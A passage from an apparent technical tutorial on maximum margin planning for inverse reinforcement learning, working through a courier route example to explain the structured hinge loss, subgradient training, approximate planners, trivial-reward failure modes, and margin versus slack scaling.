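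The bound can be loose. With weights (1,1), the courier's planner returns E, which has a task loss of zero, but the hinge loss is 3 because route D has an augmented score of 1 + 4 = 5 and E scores 2. The bound also applies only to the task loss, which is the designer's measure of departure from the demonstration. A path with a small task loss could still have a low value under the expert's true reward if the penalty map poorly reflects what the expert cares about.

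### Planning with the task loss added

To compute H, we need the alternative with the highest augmented score. This is an ordinary planning problem with a different reward map, so the planner needs no changes. When the planner uses costs, the algorithm gives it the cost map minus the penalty map. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) describes this subtraction as a handicap during training. It lowers the cost of cells away from the demonstrated path, with the largest reductions where the penalty is highest. If the demonstration still has the lowest cost, then its original cost is below that of every alternative by at least that alternative's task loss. Otherwise, the planner returns the path that violates this margin the most. In normal use, the robot plans without the subtraction.

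The worst violator also tells us how to change the weights. H has kinks where two alternatives tie, so it has no gradient there, but a subgradient is enough. A subgradient at w is a vector g for which H(w′) ≥ H(w) + g·(w′ − w) at every w′. If y* is the worst violator at w, then g = f(y*) − f_E is a subgradient:

H(w′) ≥ w′·f(y*) + L(y*) − w′·f_E = H(w) + (w′ − w)·(f(y*) − f_E)

The inequality holds because y* is also one of the alternatives at w′, and the equality holds because y* attains the maximum at w. If several alternatives tie for the maximum at w, any of them can serve as y*.

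The task loss affects the update only through the choice of y*, because it does not appear in g. A step against g raises the weights of features that the expert collects more of than the violator and lowers the weights of those it collects less of. If both collect the same totals, the two parts cancel, even if the paths run through different places.

The full algorithm, with slack entering linearly, is:

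```
w ← 0
for t = 1, …, T:
    g ← λw
    for each training problem i:
        r(s,a) ← w·φ_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a)   for every s and a
        y* ← optimal policy for the reward r
        g ← g + (1/n) [f_i(y*) − f_i(y_i)]
    w ← w − α_t g
    if there are constraints on w, project w onto them
return w
```

The step sizes α_t follow a schedule fixed in advance, and the objective can rise from one step to the next. With a constant step α ≤ 1/λ, Ratliff and colleagues prove that

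‖w_t − w_min‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)^t ‖w₀ − w_min‖² + αC²/λ

where w_min is the minimiser and C is a bound on the length of the subgradients. The first term shrinks geometrically. The second does not shrink, so a constant step only brings w into a region around the minimum. Steps proportional to 1/t do reach the minimum, but more slowly.

Running T iterations over n maps takes nT planner runs. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues reduce this by drawing one problem at random for each step, so each step needs only one run and its direction is right on average. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), which learns costs for self-driving cars, describes the inner planning loop as a drawback of inverse reinforcement learning. Its method avoids the loop by training on the order of the costs at positions the car can reach. The loop is an advantage in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*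 (2026), which infers the aims of several players in a game. It uses nearly the same subgradient (the features of each player's best response minus the observed features) but no task loss. Best responses take little computation in many games where equilibria take a lot, so the method scales better than those that need an equilibrium.

### The courier's first steps

On the courier's original map, the task losses are 1 for B and 4 for D. The table shows the algorithm with λ = 0.1 and a constant step of 1. Each route's entry is its score plus its task loss.

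| Updates so far | Weights w | E | B | D | Planner returns | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 | D | 4 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | D | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1.90) | 1.90 | 2.90 | 4 | D | 2.10 |
| 3 | (0, 2.71) | 2.71 | 3.71 | 4 | D | 1.29 |
| 4 | (0, 3.44) | 3.44 | 4.44 | 4 | B | 1 |
| 5 | (1, 3.10) | 4.10 | 4.10 | 5 | D | 0.90 |

At w = 0 every route scores zero, so the planner ranks routes by task loss alone and returns D. The hinge loss is 4 − 0 = 4. The subgradient is f(D) − f_E = (1,0) − (1,1) = (0,−1), and the norm penalty contributes nothing at w = 0, so the first step moves w to (0,1).

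That one step keeps the courier off the cliff, since D now scores 0 while B and E both score 1. The augmented planner still returns D three more times, because E leads D by less than the required 4. Smoothness has no weight until the fifth update, after B has become the worst violator, so until then the weights do not distinguish the expert's route from the bumpy one.

After six updates, the weights are (0.90, 3.79) and the objective is 0.97. The seventh update overshoots and raises the objective to 1.19. The minimum is 0.85, at weights (1, 4).

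### Limits that the planner imposes

The planner takes a reward for each state and action, so the task loss must also be defined for each state and action. A designer might prefer a loss of 1 for any departure from the demonstration, however long. In general, no penalty map on the original cells can express this, because a longer detour incurs more penalties. Designers can partly solve this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the path has already left the route, and applying the penalty only when the flag changes. This doubles the number of states, and losses that depend on more of the path's history require storing more information in the state.

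Some planners also restrict the sign of the costs. The robots in the 2006 experiments used A*, a search algorithm that extends partial paths in order of their cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the cost remaining. A* needs positive costs, because repeating a loop with negative total cost would keep lowering the cost of the path. Each cell's cost must therefore exceed its task loss to remain positive after augmentation. The algorithm starts at w = 0, where a task loss that counts off-route cells gives each of those cells an augmented cost of −1, so A* cannot carry out the first iteration.

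The projection step moves w back to the set of weights that keep every cost above a small positive constant, by repeatedly correcting the most violated constraint. When all features are nonnegative, Ratliff and colleagues also offer a simpler projection, which sets every weight with the wrong sign to zero. This keeps the ordinary costs from being negative, but a cell's augmented cost is still negative when the algorithm subtracts a task loss larger than the cell's ordinary cost. Requiring positive augmented costs excludes w = 0, and so changes which rewards can minimise the objective.

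### When the planner is only approximate

For many problems an optimal plan takes too long to compute. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, studied a maximiser that guarantees at least a fraction η of the best score. Let M(w) be the highest augmented score under w, and let y′ be the alternative that the approximate maximiser returns. For any other weights w′,

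(w′ − w)·f(y′) = [w′·f(y′) + L(y′)] − [w·f(y′) + L(y′)] ≤ M(w′) − ηM(w)

The first bracket is at most M(w′) because no alternative scores higher than that, and the second is at least ηM(w) by the guarantee. Rearranging gives

M(w′) ≥ M(w) + (w′ − w)·f(y′) − (1 − η)M(w)

so f(y′) is a subgradient of M except for an error of (1 − η)M(w). The paper has another theorem, about learning with subgradients whose error is a fraction δ of the objective. In the long run, such errors multiply the bound on the average loss by at most 1/(1−δ), which is an increase of 11% for δ = 0.1.

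Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that the second theorem does not allow the kind of error in the first. The planner's error is a fraction of the augmented score M(w), while the hinge loss is M(w) minus the expert's score and can be far smaller. For example, after six updates to the courier's weights, the augmented scores of E, B and D are 4.69, 4.79 and 4.90. A planner guaranteed to reach 90% of the best score needs only 4.41, so it may return E. The algorithm would then find no violation, although D still misses its margin by 0.21. The guarantee is also meaningless when all rewards are negative, as A* requires. If the best score is −10, then 90% of it is −9, which no path reaches.

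An additive guarantee avoids both difficulties. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues assume a planner that comes within ε of the best augmented score. Subtracting the expert's score leaves this gap unchanged, so the same argument gives a subgradient of the hinge itself with an error of at most ε. They prove that, with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the expected objective at the average of the weight vectors exceeds the minimum by at most the average planning error plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T. Plans can therefore be rough early in training if later ones are more accurate.

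A similar upper bound still holds. If the robot's own planner comes within ε of the best score in normal use, then w·f(ŷ) ≥ w·f_E − ε, and the task loss of its path is at most H(w) + ε. The bound is of little use when ε is as large as the task losses. *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (Kulesza and Pereira, 2007) shows that learning can fail even with an approximate method that has rigorous guarantees. One reason is that there may be no weights with which the approximate method reliably gives good predictions, so better optimisation of the weights would not help.

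The direction of the error also matters. A greedy search examines only some of the alternatives, so it can miss the worst violator and underestimate the hinge loss. A relaxation adds alternatives that do not exist, such as fractional combinations of labels, so an exact maximum over the larger set gives an upper bound on the hinge loss. Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable*, found that relaxations had theoretical advantages over greedy methods and were more robust in experiments. They focused on networks of labels in which every pair interacts, so the result may not carry over to planners.

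Ratliff and colleagues had some success with approximate maximisation in a similar problem, labelling laser-scan points as building, tree or shrubbery. An earlier group had trained on only about 30,000 of 20 million points because a commercial quadratic-programming solver used so much memory. On that training set, the subgradient method reached a lower objective than the solver in 1,950 iterations, which took about 65 minutes, the same as the solver's reported training time. A variant with Newton-type steps needed about 15 minutes. An approximate maximiser can make the computed objective too low, so this comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

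### The navigation experiments

Ratliff and colleagues tested maximum margin planning on overhead maps divided into square cells, with moves to the eight neighbouring cells. They planned with A*, used squared slack and corrected for path length.

The first experiment in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, used a colour satellite image. The features were five colour classes and smoothed copies of them, which carried information about nearby cells. Each run was trained on a single path. One path followed a road, while the other left the road quickly and approached the goal under cover of vegetation. On a separate region of the map, the costs learned from the first path produced a route along the roads, and those learned from the second produced a route through the trees. This shows that the same features and planner can produce quite different behaviour, and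 that one training path can be enough to determine which. The paper presents these results as pictures, without error measurements.

The second experiment used laser scans of an area taken from a helicopter. The features included the mean and standard deviation of elevation, reflectance and colour in each cell, along with the local shape of the surface. On held-out terrain, the planned paths often stayed close to the expert's, and where they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. Like those of the first experiment, these results are presented as pictures of typical cases. The pictures also show the loss-augmented paths, which were generally worse than the final ones, as expected, because loss augmentation rewards departures from the demonstration.

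One of the two comparisons in the second experiment was with a classifier that predicted the next move from the features of the current cell and the distance and direction to the goal. It predicted 70% to 85% of moves correctly, but its paths matched the expert's poorly. Even at 85%, the chance of twenty correct moves in a row is about 4% if the errors are independent. A planner does not accumulate errors this way, because it always returns a complete path to the goal. Ratliff and colleagues write that the classifier's loss was much larger than the other methods' losses, but they do not plot it.

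The other comparison was with costs learned by regression from hand labels, for which a trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost. The trainer had expert knowledge of the planner, went through repeated rounds of training and observation, and had seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning had already produced. The resulting map looked right, but the paths planned on it were significantly worse than those from maximum margin planning. This is the only result in the 2006 experiments with a plotted measurement, which compares the held-out loss of the two methods as training proceeds.

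This is probably because the trainer could judge which terrain was better but not how much better, and the planner's choices depend on the exact ratios between terrain costs. If terrain costs three times as much per cell as road, the planner will take a road detour up to three times as long to avoid it. Maximum margin planning adjusts these ratios by running the planner and correcting its mistakes. If the plotted loss is the task loss, the comparison somewhat favours maximum margin planning, because the algorithm minimises a bound on that loss and the regression does not. None of the experiments included Abbeel and Ng's method or tested whether the learned costs matched the expert's own preferences.

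### Imitation across maps and feature matching

Gammelli and colleagues' textbook presents maximum margin planning as a generalisation of apprenticeship learning, with slack and a policy-dependent margin. This describes the constraints well, but the two methods also have different aims. Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations in one environment, whereas Ratliff and colleagues looked for weights that produce the expert's kind of path on maps the expert has never navigated.

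Feature matching guarantees a value close to the expert's only if some policy or mixture of policies can nearly match the expert's feature counts. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell object that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy with the demonstrated feature counts, because experts are rarely optimal and do not act in the planner's simplified model. Mixtures can often match these counts, but infinitely many do, and they can behave very differently. Maximum margin planning returns a single reward, which its planner uses to compute a single path on each map. It does not assume that the expert is maximising a reward, and it gives no guarantee about the path's value under the expert's true reward.

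The courier's two maps show the effect of the change of aim. On the original map, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can find route E and still end with weights of (0,−1). With E closed, D scores 0 and B scores −1 under these weights, so the courier takes the cliff road. Maximum margin planning can train on both maps. If D again has a task loss of 4 on the second map, the hinge losses are zero on both maps when w₁ ≥ 1, w₂ ≥ 4 and w₂ ≥ w₁ + 4. The smallest weights that satisfy these conditions are (1,5), which minimise the objective for any positive λ up to 1/12. With these weights, the courier takes E when it is open and B when it is closed.

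## When the zero reward or another trivial reward minimises the loss

Maximum margin planning starts at w = 0 and leaves it only if some other reward has a lower objective. In the courier's case the planner found violations at zero, because the designer had set task losses of 1 and 4. Without a task loss there would have been none. What is left of the hinge is then the suboptimality loss, which measures how much better the best alternative scores than the expert under w:

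S(w) = max over y of w·f(y) − w·f_E

### Why the suboptimality loss favours zero

If the planner can return the demonstration, S is never negative. At w = 0 every path scores zero, so S(0) = 0 and the zero reward minimises S whatever the expert did. Adding a squared-norm penalty makes zero the only minimiser, because the penalty is positive everywhere else.

S is also proportional to the size of w. The courier who varies the route has f_E = (0.75, 0.75). Under weights (1, 1), always taking E would be better by 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. Under (0.1, 0.1) the loss is 0.05, although both rewards rank the routes in the same order. An optimiser can therefore keep reducing the loss by shrinking w, without learning anything about the courier.

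This happens because S is measured in units of the learned reward. An observer would rather know how much the planner's path ŷ loses under the expert's true weights w*, which is w*·f_E − w*·f(ŷ). Shrinking w does not change ŷ, so it does not reduce this quantity. But the quantity depends on the unknown w* and is not convex in w. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that the suboptimality loss is the same expression with the two weight vectors exchanged. The exchange makes the loss convex and computable from the demonstration alone, and it also allows w = 0 to minimise it.

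The obvious fix is to require ‖w‖ = 1, which rules out the zero reward. It rules out no other ranking of policies, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks them. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also require that the features are not trivially zero, because if they were, a weight vector of length 1 would still give every alternative the same score.

Requiring the weight vector w to have length 1 makes the problem non-convex. The vectors of length 1 form the surface of a ball, and the midpoint between w and −w is zero, which is not on the surface. A local search can therefore stop at a minimum that is not the global one. The problem is more manageable if size is measured by the largest absolute weight. With k features, the vectors whose largest absolute weight is 1 form the surface of a box with 2k faces. Each face is a convex set on which one weight is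 fixed at 1 or −1 and the others range between −1 and 1. Solving one problem per face and keeping the best answer gives the global minimum, and each problem is a linear program when planning can be written as one. For the courier who varies the route, two of the four programs reach a minimum loss of 0.25, with weights (1,0) and (0,1), and the other two reach 0.5.

That tie shows that a small change in the data can greatly change the reward the repair returns. For a w of length 1, S(w) is the distance from f_E to the line perpendicular to w that bounds the attainable features in direction w. The best w is therefore perpendicular to the nearest edge of the attainable set. The point (0.75, 0.75) is 0.25 away from both the edge between E and D and the edge between E and B. If the courier takes B on 26% of trips and D on 24%, the second edge is nearer, and the repair returns (0,1), which depends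 only on the cliff. If the two percentages are swapped, it returns (1,0), which depends only on smoothness. Chan and colleagues describe a similar instability in inverse linear optimisation. For a related loss, excluding zero leaves a cost vector perpendicular to one of the constraints, so a small change in the data can turn it through a large angle.

A convex restriction on the weights avoids the search over faces. Syed and Schapire, for example, use non-negative weights that sum to 1, but this requires the designer to know the sign of every feature. Chan and colleagues also review a relative version of the loss, which divides the expert's cost by the lowest attainable cost and subtracts 1. Rescaling the weights leaves this ratio unchanged, so shrinking them doesn't reduce the loss, and the optimiser can fix the scale by setting the lowest cost to 1. But the relative loss also has trivial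 minimisers. If all paths have the same number of steps, a constant cost per step gives them all the same total cost, and the relative loss is zero.

### When zero minimises the structured hinge

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call the structured hinge an augmented suboptimality loss, since it adds the task loss inside the maximum. This raises the value at zero to the largest task loss:

H(0) = L_max

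For the courier, the zero reward has a hinge loss of 4, whereas the weights (1,4) reduce the loss to 0. The zero reward no longer gives zero loss, but it can still minimise H in some problems. With one demonstration, it does so if and only if f_E lies in the convex hull of the feature vectors of the paths with task loss L_max.

To see that the condition is sufficient, write f_E = Σ p_j f(y_j), where the y_j are worst paths and the p_j are probabilities. A maximum is at least as large as any average, so for every w

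H(w) ≥ Σ p_j [w·f(y_j) + L_max] − w·f_E = L_max = H(0)

It is also necessary. If f_E lies outside the hull, some plane separates them, so there is a direction u in which the expert scores higher than every worst path. Take w = εu for a small positive ε. Each worst path now contributes L_max − εu·(f_E − f(y)), which is below L_max. Every other path started below L_max and stays there if ε is small enough. So H(εu) is less than H(0), and zero is not a minimiser. (The argument needs a finite number of alternatives. In a finite decision process the deterministic policies are enough, because one of them always attains the maximum.)

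The courier's only worst path is D, so the hull is the single point (1,0). The expert's features, (1,1), lie outside it, so the zero reward does not minimise the loss. More generally, when there is a single worst path, zero is a minimiser only if that path has the same features as the expert's. This is why a graded task loss usually prevents zero from being a minimiser. A loss of 1 for any departure from the expert's path is less effective, because it makes every alternative a worst path and the hull as large as possible. Zero then minimises the hinge loss whenever no reward makes the expert's path strictly the best.

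Even with a graded loss, many paths can have the maximum loss. Suppose a robot must cross ten cells between a start and a goal, and the demonstration crosses five cells of grass and five of gravel. The map also has a path with ten cells of grass and another with ten of gravel, and neither shares a cell with the demonstration. If the task loss counts cells off the demonstrated path, both have the maximum loss of 10. The demonstration's features, (5,5), are halfway between (10,0) and (0,10), so no weights on grass and gravel can give it a higher reward than both other paths. The zero reward therefore minimises the hinge loss.

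With n demonstrations the condition applies to sums. Zero minimises the average hinge if and only if we can choose a point q_i from the hull of the worst paths in each problem i so that

Σ f_i(y_i) = Σ q_i

The first half of the argument above gives H_i(w) ≥ L_i,max + w·(q_i − f_i(y_i)) for each problem, and the terms in w cancel when we add these bounds. The second half uses a plane that separates the two sums. Zero can therefore minimise the average loss without minimising the hinge loss of any single problem, so disagreement among experts is one way that zero can become a minimiser again.

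### Penalties that shrink w and penalties that erase it

The full objective also includes the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², which does not affect the condition. If a small step εu from w = 0 lowers the hinge, it does so by an amount proportional to ε, while the penalty rises by only (λ/2)ε²‖u‖². For small enough ε, the step therefore lowers the full objective, however large λ is. The penalty does limit the length of w. At the minimum, λw is the average of the expert's advantages over the worst violators, so ‖w‖ is at most C/λ, where C is the greatest distance between the expert's features and those of an alternative.

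A penalty on absolute values, λ Σ|w_j|, behaves differently because it also rises in proportion to ε. Zero minimises the objective if and only if some point q in the hull of the worst paths differs from f_E by at most λ in every feature. If such a point exists, H(w) ≥ L_max + w·(q − f_E) ≥ L_max − λ Σ|w_j|, so the objective, which includes the penalty, is at least L_max. If none exists, a plane separates the hull from the box of points within λ of f_E in every feature, and a small step from zero along the plane's normal, towards the box, lowers the objective. In the courier example, the only choice is q = (1,0), which differs from f_E = (1,1) by 0 in the first feature and 1 in the second, so the threshold is λ = 1.

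The courier's hinge is max(0, 1 − w₁, 4 − w₂), which is simple enough to solve for every λ.

| λ | Minimiser with the squared norm | Minimiser with absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 3.5) | (1, 4) |
| 0.75 | (0, 1.33) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Under the squared norm, the weights shrink gradually. Even at λ = 2, the reward (0, 0.5) keeps the courier off the cliff, since the scale of the reward doesn't affect the plan. With absolute values, the weights stay at (1, 4) up to λ = 0.5, then jump to (0, 3), and are zero beyond λ = 1. Multiplying both task losses by ten would multiply the nonzero weights by ten but not change the two thresholds. Measuring a feature in different units would change the thresholds, because they depend on differences in features.

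Ng and Russell's linear program also penalises absolute values, and it has a threshold for a related reason. Doubling R doubles both the gap that the program maximises and the penalty. If the gap exceeds the penalty for any reward, the program therefore scales such a reward up until some entry reaches the ceiling R_max. Otherwise it returns zero. The program switches to zero when λ exceeds the largest achievable ratio of the gap to the sum of absolute values. For the courier, this ratio is the smaller weight divided by the sum of the weights, which is never more than one half, so the program returned (1,1) below λ = 0.5 and (0,0) above it.

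According to The Gradient's account of this method, a larger λ gives a simpler reward. This is true below the threshold, but above it the reward is zero, so a user who raises λ to get a readable answer should check that the reward hasn't jumped to zero. Below the threshold, the scale of the reward is set by an arbitrary ceiling in Ng and Russell's program and by the size of the task loss in the structured hinge.

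### An expert halfway between two routes

The hull condition also helps identify failures. Suppose there is no route E, and the expert takes a road that is smooth for half its length and runs along the cliff for the other half, with features (0.5, 0.5). The alternatives are still B, with features (0, 1), and D, with features (1, 0), so the expert's features are exactly halfway between theirs.

First let B and D both have a task loss of 1. Then

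H(w) = 1 + |w₁ − w₂|/2

which is smallest when the two weights are equal. Zero is one of the minimisers, and with any penalty on size it is the only one. The others are no more informative on this map, because equal weights give all three routes the same score.

With the task losses restored to 1 for B and 4 for D, only D is a worst path, so zero is no longer a minimiser. The hinge is the larger of 1 + (w₂ − w₁)/2 and 4 − (w₂ − w₁)/2, and it is smallest where the two are equal, at w₂ − w₁ = 3. The shortest weight vector with this difference is (−1.5, 1.5).

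| Route | Features | Score | Task loss | Score plus task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (bumpy) | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D (dangerous) | (1, 0) | −1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

This reward lowers the hinge loss from 4 to 2.5, so by that measure it is a clear improvement on zero. But it also ranks the bumpy route above the expert's and penalises smooth roads, although nothing the expert did suggests either preference. Since the expert's score is always the average of the other two, any lead over D is matched by an equal deficit against B. Minimising the loss produces this deficit because the designer set a margin of 4 over D and only 1 over B. If the designer had swapped the margins, the same demonstration would have given (1.5, −1.5), which ranks the cliff road best of the three.

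The expert may not have made a mistake here. If the true weights are (1,1), all three routes are equally good, so taking the middle one is optimal. The true reward then has a hinge loss of 4, the same as the zero reward, so minimising the loss selects the misleading reward over the true one. Raising λ does not help, because above λ = 1/3 the squared penalty shrinks the weights to (−1/(2λ), 1/(2λ)), which rank the routes in the same order.

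Slack in maximum margin planning does not guarantee a reward that is both nontrivial and informative. The program still returns zero when the losses are equal. With unequal losses, the reward is nontrivial, but its direction carries information only about the penalty map, not the expert. These cases limit the advantage over apprenticeship learning that Gammelli and colleagues attribute to slack, which is that it allows a "nontrivial and informative reward vector" even when the demonstrations are imperfect.

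### A reward that copies the task loss

The opposite problem comes from features that can express too much. Suppose some weights v reproduce the penalty map, so that v·φ(s,a) = l(s,a) for every state and action. Adding up along a path gives v·f(y) = L(y). Now use the negative of this map as the reward, w = −v. For every path y,

w·f(y) + L(y) = −L(y) + L(y) = 0

and the demonstration scores w·f_E = −L(y_E) = 0, where y_E is the demonstration itself. So the hinge loss is exactly zero. Every alternative falls short of the expert by precisely its own task loss, which is what the margin requires. The reward amounts to an instruction to stay on the demonstrated path, and the designer wrote that instruction down before training began.

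One indicator feature per cell makes this possible on any map. A learner with such features can memorise the demonstration with no violations, but the weights it finds are useless on a map with different cells.

The courier's reward also copies the task loss. Under the weights (1,4), routes E, B and D score 5, 4 and 1, which is 5 minus their task losses of 0, 1 and 4. The constant 5 does not change the ranking. With three routes and two features, the weights can set E's lead over each other route separately, and the minimiser sets these leads to the designer's margins. The demonstration showed that both weights are positive, but their sizes came from the penalty map. When E was closed on a second map, the same two weights had to fit both maps, and the resulting weights (1,5) no longer copied the task loss on the first map.

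A norm penalty gives partial protection. A copy built from indicator features needs a weight of −1 on every penalised cell. On a map with 10,000 cells and a path of 150 cells, the squared length of that weight vector is 9,850. If a few shared features such as slope or vegetation explain the path with moderate weights, the squared length is much smaller. If they don't, the norm penalty only raises the objective value of the memorised solution.

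Ratliff and colleagues' satellite experiment was fairly safe in this respect because its colour features cannot distinguish one stretch of road from others of the same colour. The result would be harder to judge if the features included, for example, distance from the nearest road, and the demonstration followed that road. A smoothed penalty map would then look much like that feature, and a copy of the task loss would look much like a sensible preference for roads.

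### Constant step costs

The positive costs that A* needs rule out the zero reward, but another uninformative reward can take its place.

Suppose every cell belongs to exactly one terrain class, with one indicator feature per class, and every cell must cost at least c. Each weight must then be −c or lower, and the smallest-norm vector that meets this constraint has every weight equal to −c. As λ grows, the minimiser approaches this vector, whereas without the minimum cost it would approach zero. With these weights, every cell costs c, so the cost of a path is c times its number of steps, and the planner returns the path with the fewest steps.

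The constant rewards that Zhu and colleagues describe make every policy optimal because their decision process never ends. When paths instead end at a goal, a constant negative reward favours short routes. The resulting behaviour looks plausible, so this reward is harder to notice than a reward of zero.

A constant cost can also fit the demonstration perfectly. Suppose an expert walks ten steps in a straight line on an open grid with moves in four directions, and the task loss counts each step that enters a cell off the line. Any other path to the goal is at least two steps longer. The hardest one to separate from the demonstration steps sideways, runs parallel to the line and steps back at the end, which takes twelve steps and incurs a task loss of 11. A constant cost of 5.5 per step puts this path's total cost exactly 11 above the demonstration's, which meets the required margin. Longer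 detours exceed their margins, so the hinge loss is zero whatever the terrain. With a straight demonstration, the loss therefore can't distinguish an expert who prefers meadows from one who only wants the shortest path. The winding path through the trees in Ratliff and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a terrain preference, because a constant cost would not have produced it.

### Testing the remedies on the same expert

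The expert with features (0.5, 0.5) is a good test for the usual remedies. The table gives the minimiser of the structured hinge under each remedy, with λ = 0.1 for any squared penalty. The last column shows which route the courier would choose with the unequal-loss weights if route E opened.

| Remedy | Losses 1 and 1 | Losses 1 and 4 | Choice if E opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (−1.5, 1.5) | B |
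| Unit length | (0.71, 0.71) or (−0.71, −0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | B |
| Prior at (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0.5, 3.5) | E |
| Non-negative weights | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | E or B |
| Second map with E, B and D | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | E |

None of the remedies ranks the expert's own route first. With equal losses, all three routes tie on the expert's map, and with unequal losses, route B ranks first in every row. The remedies can only change what the reward implies on other maps.

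Requiring unit length is the least helpful. It forces a choice even where the data contain no information, and here the two candidates are exact opposites with the same loss, one rewarding smooth and safe roads and the other penalising them. A fixed length also conflicts with the margin, which already sets the scale of w. In the original problem with route E, the weights need a length of at least 4.12 to meet both margins. At length 1, the best choice is (0,1), which uses the whole length for the larger margin and gives smoothness zero weight.

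A designer can include a prior guess w̄ at the weights by penalising ‖w − w̄‖² instead of ‖w‖². Ratliff and colleagues suggest this, and Chan and colleagues describe distance from a prior estimate as the most common objective in classical inverse optimisation. If the demonstration provides no information about the reward, the learned weights equal w̄, so their origin is at least clear. In the table, the guess also keeps both weights positive when the losses are unequal. However, a good guess makes the method look better than it is, so researchers should compare the learned weights with w̄ before attributing good results to the demonstration.

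The zero reward satisfies every sign constraint, although these constraints are often described as ruling out trivial rewards. It also satisfies another kind of constraint that Ratliff and colleagues propose, that one area must cost at least twice as much as another, because twice zero is zero. Such constraints make zero a minimiser more often, because they exclude some other rewards but not zero. With non-negative weights, zero minimises the hinge whenever some average of the worst paths has at least as much of every feature as the expert. An expert who takes a bumpy cliff road when E is the worst path meets this condition. Zero is a reasonable answer in that case, because the alternative is to conclude that the expert likes danger.

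Of the remedies in the table, only a second map adds new data from the expert. With equal losses, it changes the learned weights from zero to (1,1), and the signs of both weights are now based on an observed choice. More maps with the same two features would still leave the first demonstration unexplained, because no weights on smoothness and safety can favour a road that is halfway between the other two.

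Another feature could explain the expert's choice. Suppose the expert's road is a kilometre shorter than B and D, which have the same length, and the third feature is the distance saved. The routes then have features (0.5, 0.5, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the expert's route is outside the hull of the other two. The shortest weight vector that meets margins of 1 and 4 is (−1.33, 1.33, 2.67). It ranks the expert's route first, although the unequal losses still put a negative weight on smoothness. A feature that marks the road the expert took would have the same values, 1, 0 and 0, and would get the same weight, so this map can't distinguish the two explanations. A second map can if a different road saves distance there, because the distance feature would apply to that road, while the mark applies only to the expert's road on the first map.

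## How margin scaling and slack scaling change the recovered reward

The courier's reward had weights (1,4) because the designer asked for a lead of 1 over the bumpy route and 4 over the cliff road. Other ways of turning task losses into constraints give different rewards for the same demonstration.

### Two places to put the task loss

Write m(y) = w·f_E − w·f(y) for the expert's lead over an alternative y. Tsochantaridis and colleagues extended the margin that Taskar and colleagues used for handwritten words to any task loss, a rule known as margin scaling, and proposed slack scaling as a second option. Slack scaling requires a lead of 1 over every alternative and multiplies each violation by the alternative's task loss. With ζ for the slack, the two rules are:

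| | Margin scaling | Slack scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint for each alternative y | m(y) ≥ L(y) − ζ | m(y) ≥ 1 − ζ/L(y) |
| Loss | max over y of [L(y) − m(y)] | max over y of L(y)[1 − m(y)] |

Like the structured hinge, the slack-scaled loss is convex and never smaller than the task loss of ŷ, the path the planner returns in normal use. Since ŷ scores at least as high as the expert's path, the lead m(ŷ) is zero or negative. The bracket is therefore at least 1, and the product is at least L(ŷ).

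Margin scaling and slack scaling differ in how they treat alternatives that the expert already outscores. Take an alternative with a task loss of 4. If the expert outscores it by 2, its violation is 2 under margin scaling and zero under slack scaling. If it outscores the expert by 2, its violation is 6 under margin scaling and 12 under slack scaling. At this task loss, slack scaling penalizes alternatives that outscore the expert more heavily than margin scaling does, but it doesn't penalize those that trail by at least one unit.

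### The courier's reward under each rule

If no slack is allowed, margin scaling gives (1,4), as before. Slack scaling requires the leads over B and D, which are w₁ and w₂, to be at least 1, so the shortest weight vector is (1,1). The task loss doesn't affect the slack-scaling result because it only multiplies violations, and there are none.

Suppose the courier now chooses between a path with features (1,0) and one with features (0,1). Under the weights (1,4), the paths score 1 and 4, so the courier takes the second, which is safe but bumpy. Under (1,1), the courier is indifferent. The demonstration is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which path is better. Margin scaling favors the safe path because of the designer's opinion that the cliff road is four times as serious a departure. Under slack scaling, that opinion doesn't affect the weights, but the resulting equal weights are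 no better supported, since they come from a uniform margin and a preference for short weight vectors.

Which reward is more useful therefore depends on what the task loss measures. If the designer chose the values 1 and 4 because cliffs are worse than bumps, margin scaling adds useful information to the reward. But if the task loss only counts cells off the demonstrated path, a long detour gets a large margin just because it is long, and the reward reflects a ratio unrelated to anyone's preferences.

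Slack scaling also fails to fix two earlier problems. First, a reward that copies the task loss gives the expert a lead of L(y) over each alternative y, so its slack-scaled loss is zero whenever every alternative has a task loss of at least 1. Second, for the expert halfway between B and D, with task losses of 1 and 4, the slack-scaled minimiser for small λ is (−0.6, 0.6), which points in the same misleading direction as the margin-scaled minimiser, (−1.5, 1.5).

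### What happens as the regularisation grows

With slack allowed, the weights also depend on λ. At the minimum of the margin-scaled objective, λw is a weighted average of the expert's advantages over the worst violators. The advantage is (1,0) over B and (0,1) over D, so λw = (p, q), where p and q are the shares of B and D in the average. If the hinge loss is positive, p + q = 1. If it is zero, the demonstration ties with the violators and can also have a share in the average, so p + q can be less than 1.

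The weights (1,4) need p = λ and q = 4λ, which is possible as long as 5λ ≤ 1. They are therefore the solution up to λ = 1/5. Beyond that point both margins are violated, by equal amounts, so 1 − w₁ = 4 − w₂. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 1/λ, this gives

w₁ = (1/λ − 3)/2 and w₂ = (1/λ + 3)/2

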